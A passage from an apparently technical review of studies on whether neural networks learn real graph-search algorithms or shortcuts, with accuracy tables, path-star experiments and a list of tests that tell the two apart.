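This may explain why adding layers did not help in the original experiment. A three-layer model has a capacity of 27, and the shortest path between two nodes of a 20-node graph has at most 19 edges. No training graph exceeded the model's capacity, so the theory's explanation for degree counting doesn't apply. But none came close to that capacity either. If so, the paths in the training data can be too short for a model's depth as well as too long, and the proof about gradients covers only paths that are too long.

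### Rare cases that average accuracy hides

The path-finding models of Saparov and colleagues also depended strongly on their training graphs. The "naive" training set consisted of random directed graphs without cycles, most of which needed a lookahead of only one or two. Longer lookaheads became exponentially rarer. A second set consisted of star-shaped graphs with varying numbers and lengths of arms, and the balanced set contained every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally often. The table gives each model's accuracy on new graphs:

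| Trained on | Naive graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 10 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Star-shaped | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balanced | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The naive and balanced models would both score 0.99 on a test of naive graphs alone. The difference appears only when the test includes cases that are rare in the naive set. The naive model's partial recovery at long lookaheads probably comes from guessing rather than search. With at most 41 nodes, a graph with a lookahead of 20 has room for only two branches, so a random choice between them is right half the time. Shorter lookaheads leave room for more branches, so guesses succeed less often.

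Success on long searches doesn't guarantee success on ordinary graphs. The star-trained model was almost perfect at every lookahead in the balanced set but scored only 0.65 on naive graphs, where paths can branch and rejoin in ways a star doesn't allow.

These results also affect how to read the evidence for path merging, the algorithm the researchers traced in their models. At a lookahead of 5, they found an unbroken chain of merges in 88% of the naive model's examples, although that model's accuracy was 0.26. Only 23% of those merges joined the largest sets available, compared with 73% in the balanced model. A trace of the right algorithm therefore does not show that the algorithm determines the answer. The evidence is more convincing for the balanced model because its answers were also right.

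### When the answer reveals its own next step

A shortcut can also prevent a model from learning the algorithm in the first place. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found this in path-star graphs given in the prompt. Suppose the prompt lists the edges of two arms in random order, with node 1 as the start and node 7 as the goal:

```
1→2→3→4
1→5→6→7        answer: 1 5 6 7
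```

During next-token training, the model receives the correct answer up to the current position. After receiving 1 5, it can find 6 by looking up the only edge that leaves 5, and it can then find 7 from 6 in the same way, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

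The lookup fails only at the first step, because node 1 has two outgoing edges. To choose 5, the model has to trace the path back from 7 to 6 to 5. Once it has learned the lookup, only the loss on this one token can train it to do this. A partly correct trace doesn't reduce that loss, so with C possible operations at each of l steps, the model has to find the one right combination among C^l.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small GPT-style models, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba models on 200,000 graphs of the same shape. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms. To check for the cheat, the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first node. The models then followed the arm containing that node to its end in almost 100% of cases, except on some graphs with many arms.

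Two changes to training support the explanation. In the first, the models had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start. Even models trained from scratch solved this task, because every node except the start has only one incoming edge. In the second, the researchers replaced the revealed part of the answer with identical blank tokens. Most models then couldn't fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the whole path and generalised. When they did, accuracy rose earlier for nodes further along the path, as expected if the model worked backwards from the goal.

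The edge lookup follows an arm correctly even on new graphs, and a correct algorithm could use it for every step but the first. It does harm during training, by removing most of the signal that could have taught the model to search. This problem depends on the graph being in the prompt. Models that Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained to memorise one fixed path-star graph learned to choose the right arm.

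### Is the cheat the main obstacle?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, shows that GPT-style models can learn the task while the lookup remains available. One method that worked was to pick the training target from anywhere on the arm instead of always using its end. In the example, a target of 5 requires no search, a target of 6 requires one step back, and a target of 7 requires two. The model learns from the easier targets a step that it must repeat for the harder ones. Training on arms of different lengths also worked, as did training on certain trees and testing on path-stars.

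This helps explain why Saparov and colleagues succeeded with star-shaped graphs. They varied the length of the arms, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on a single length. Saparov and colleagues also used models without a causal mask, and trained them to predict only the next node, so the training data revealed no part of the answer.

Frydenlund's methods worked only on small graphs, with two to five arms, and became less reliable as the number or length of the arms grew. Another of his experiments suggests that choosing an arm isn't the hard part. He asked models to list the first node of every arm paired with its last node, which requires tracing the arms but not choosing between them. The models learned to identify the first and last nodes but mostly failed to pair them, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task.

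In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the cheat by training models to output only the first node. Each model saw arms of only one length, so it had no easier cases to build on. An eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned the task with arms of three edges but not four, even when the researchers made it deeper or wider. A single all-or-nothing signal is therefore enough to make longer searches hard to discover, even when models can't use the cheat.

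Large pretrained models got only somewhat further. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached arms of five edges. GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These figures are generous, because a model counted as reaching a length if it did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms. When models could write out the backward path, they solved arms of twenty edges after 20 training updates.

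In training, the small transformer first learned a shortcut, which was to name any neighbour of the start node. This is right 1/k of the time on a graph with k arms. The model then either learned the full search algorithm or memorised the training graphs. With ten arms, it did not even learn the shortcut.

Errors helped to distinguish these possibilities in the larger models. Fine-tuned models that had learned to search five-edge arms also handled arms of up to eight edges, though less accurately. When they failed on longer arms, they mostly named a later node on the correct arm. Wrong guesses among the start's neighbours would instead be the first nodes of wrong arms. The errors therefore fit a backward search that stops too early.

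### Shortcut or valid reduction?

Some rules give the right answer for a good reason without a full search. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, found an example in a graph neural network, a model that keeps a vector for each node and updates it from the vectors of the node's neighbours. They trained a two-layer network to predict each node's distance from a source and whether the source could reach it. Distance here is the total length of the edges on the shortest path, and edges can have different lengths.

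The network learned the distances with the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which repeatedly updates each node's distance to the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the edge between them. The source starts at 0 and every other node at 1,000, a number larger than any real path. For reachability, the researchers had expected a separate breadth-first search, which spreads a yes-or-no mark outwards from the source. Instead, the network computed

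```
reachability score = 2.65 − 0.29 × (internal distance value)
```

A positive score means "reachable", so the network's cut-off for its distance value is about 9. The network was 100% accurate on test graphs of up to 200 nodes, although its training graphs had at most six nodes. Calling every node reachable would have scored 82%. He and colleagues found the rule only by isolating 11 of the network's 18,432 connections and reading their weights. They call it a shortcut that even a large test on new kinds of graph did not reveal.

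Most of this computation is a valid reduction by the definition used here. A node is reachable exactly when its distance is finite, so a network that computes distances correctly doesn't need a second search. The fixed cut-off is the weak point, because multiplying every edge length by the same number leaves reachability unchanged but could move a reachable node's distance value past the cut-off. Testing the network on rescaled graphs would show whether the cut-off fails in practice.

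Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on which graphs the claim covers. Comparing two coordinates works on Roy and Saparov's two-dimensional grids, but would fail on many other graphs. However, each of their models learned one fixed graph, so the relevant test was on node pairs left out of training. Comparing coordinates is a legitimate way for such a model to store reachability. The rule would be a shortcut only if the claim were that the model could work out reachability for any set of edges.

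### Memorised edges in a task with the graph in the prompt

A model can memorize edges even when each prompt supplies its own graph. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) generated one large graph and had five-layer GPT-style models find shortest paths in small parts of it. They analyzed the models with circuit tracing, which replaces the feed-forward layers with sparse features that are easier to interpret and tracks how those features contribute to an output.

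The traces contained signs of two processes. When a model predicted node 5 on the path 4→5→7, it had merged the edges (4,5) and (5,7) from the prompt. But when the researchers prompted a model with just one node, it predicted that node's neighbours in the large graph with high precision. In models with larger hidden states, the embeddings alone were enough to recover all the neighbours.

Training curves suggest that the models memorized the large graph first. When that graph had only ten nodes, they soon reached 100% accuracy at finding paths from a prompt that gave just the start and the goal. They were slower to learn to use only the edges in the prompt. With 50 nodes, more of the predicted paths were valid in the large graph than in the part shown in the prompt. Any path that is valid in the part is also valid in the whole, so this gap means that some predicted paths used edges the prompt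 did not contain.

A memorised edge helps whenever it is also in the prompt, does harm when the prompt omits it, and is useless when the prompt comes from a different graph. High accuracy on new parts of the same large graph is therefore weak evidence that a model reads its edges from the prompt. The single-node experiment doesn't show how much memory contributes to a normal answer either, because a model with no graph to read can only use memory. A more direct test would remove one memorised edge from the prompt and check whether the model still uses it.

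### Why a model can contain both

Training lowers the total loss but doesn't require the model to use a single method. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, evidence from an algorithm and a shortcut can add up in the final score. Suppose each node has an edge to itself, as before, and a one-layer model scores each pair of nodes by the number of three-step walks between them plus a tenth of the product of their degrees. The model answers "connected" when the score is above 1.

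| Pair of nodes | Walks | Degree product | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite nodes of the ring | 2 | 9 | 2.9 | connected (right) |
| In different triangles | 0 | 9 | 0.9 | not connected (right) |
| Connected, four edges apart, three neighbours each | 0 | 16 | 1.6 | connected (right) |
| In different five-node cliques | 0 | 25 | 2.5 | connected (wrong) |

The model passes the ring-and-triangles test because the walks determine its answer. Its degree term also lets it identify connected pairs that are too far apart for one layer. If the training data contained many such pairs and few separate cliques, removing the degree term would raise the loss, so training would keep it.

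The two-layer models that failed on chains were probably mixtures of this kind. In their training graphs, each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of an edge. Such a graph contains on average about 0.76 isolated pairs, or two nodes joined only to each other. Each of these nodes has one neighbour, as does a node at the end of a branch in a larger component, so the nodes they are connected to can't be determined from degree alone. The models got almost every such graph entirely right, so they must have followed some edges, even though what they learned did not carry over to two chains.

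A model can also use a shortcut in cases its algorithm can't handle. For example, the tree-searching model of Brinkmann and colleagues traced the path back from the goal when the path was short, and avoided leaves when the goal was further away. Whether a model uses an algorithm or a shortcut may therefore depend on the group of graphs, which average accuracy wouldn't show.

### Tests that separate the explanations

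Editing an edge is an especially useful test because a small change to the prompt can change the correct answer for many pairs of nodes. Adding one edge between two ten-node cliques connects 100 more pairs but leaves the degree of 18 of the 20 nodes unchanged. All nodes are then within three edges of each other, so even a one-layer model has the capacity to get every pair right.

The distance at which a model fails can also indicate which algorithm it uses. A six-layer model that traces back one edge per layer can cover five edges, whereas one that uses the matrix method of Ye and colleagues could cover 729. A drop in accuracy is evidence about the algorithm only if the training data included longer distances. The naive model of Saparov and colleagues failed at a lookahead of 5 because it had seen too few such examples, not because six layers are too few.

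Each test below rules out some explanations and leaves others open:

| Test | Result that supports an algorithm | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-degree pairs | The model connects opposite nodes in the ring but not the same nodes in two triangles | Answers based on degree alone | A degree rule that adds to a correct method |
| Unseen graph families | Accuracy stays high on chains, cliques and long lookaheads | Rules that hold only in the training family | Rules that also happen to hold in the families tested |
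| Failure at the predicted diameter | Accuracy is high up to the algorithm's limit and drops just beyond it | Rules whose accuracy does not depend on distance | Another method with the same limit |
| Editing one edge | Every pair that the edit connects or separates changes, and the others do not | Recall of memorised edges, and answers based on overall degree | A method that works only for the kinds of edit tested |
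| Interventions on hidden states | Changing an encoded edge changes the answers that depend on it | A decodable graph that the model does not use | A shortcut that uses the same encoded edges |
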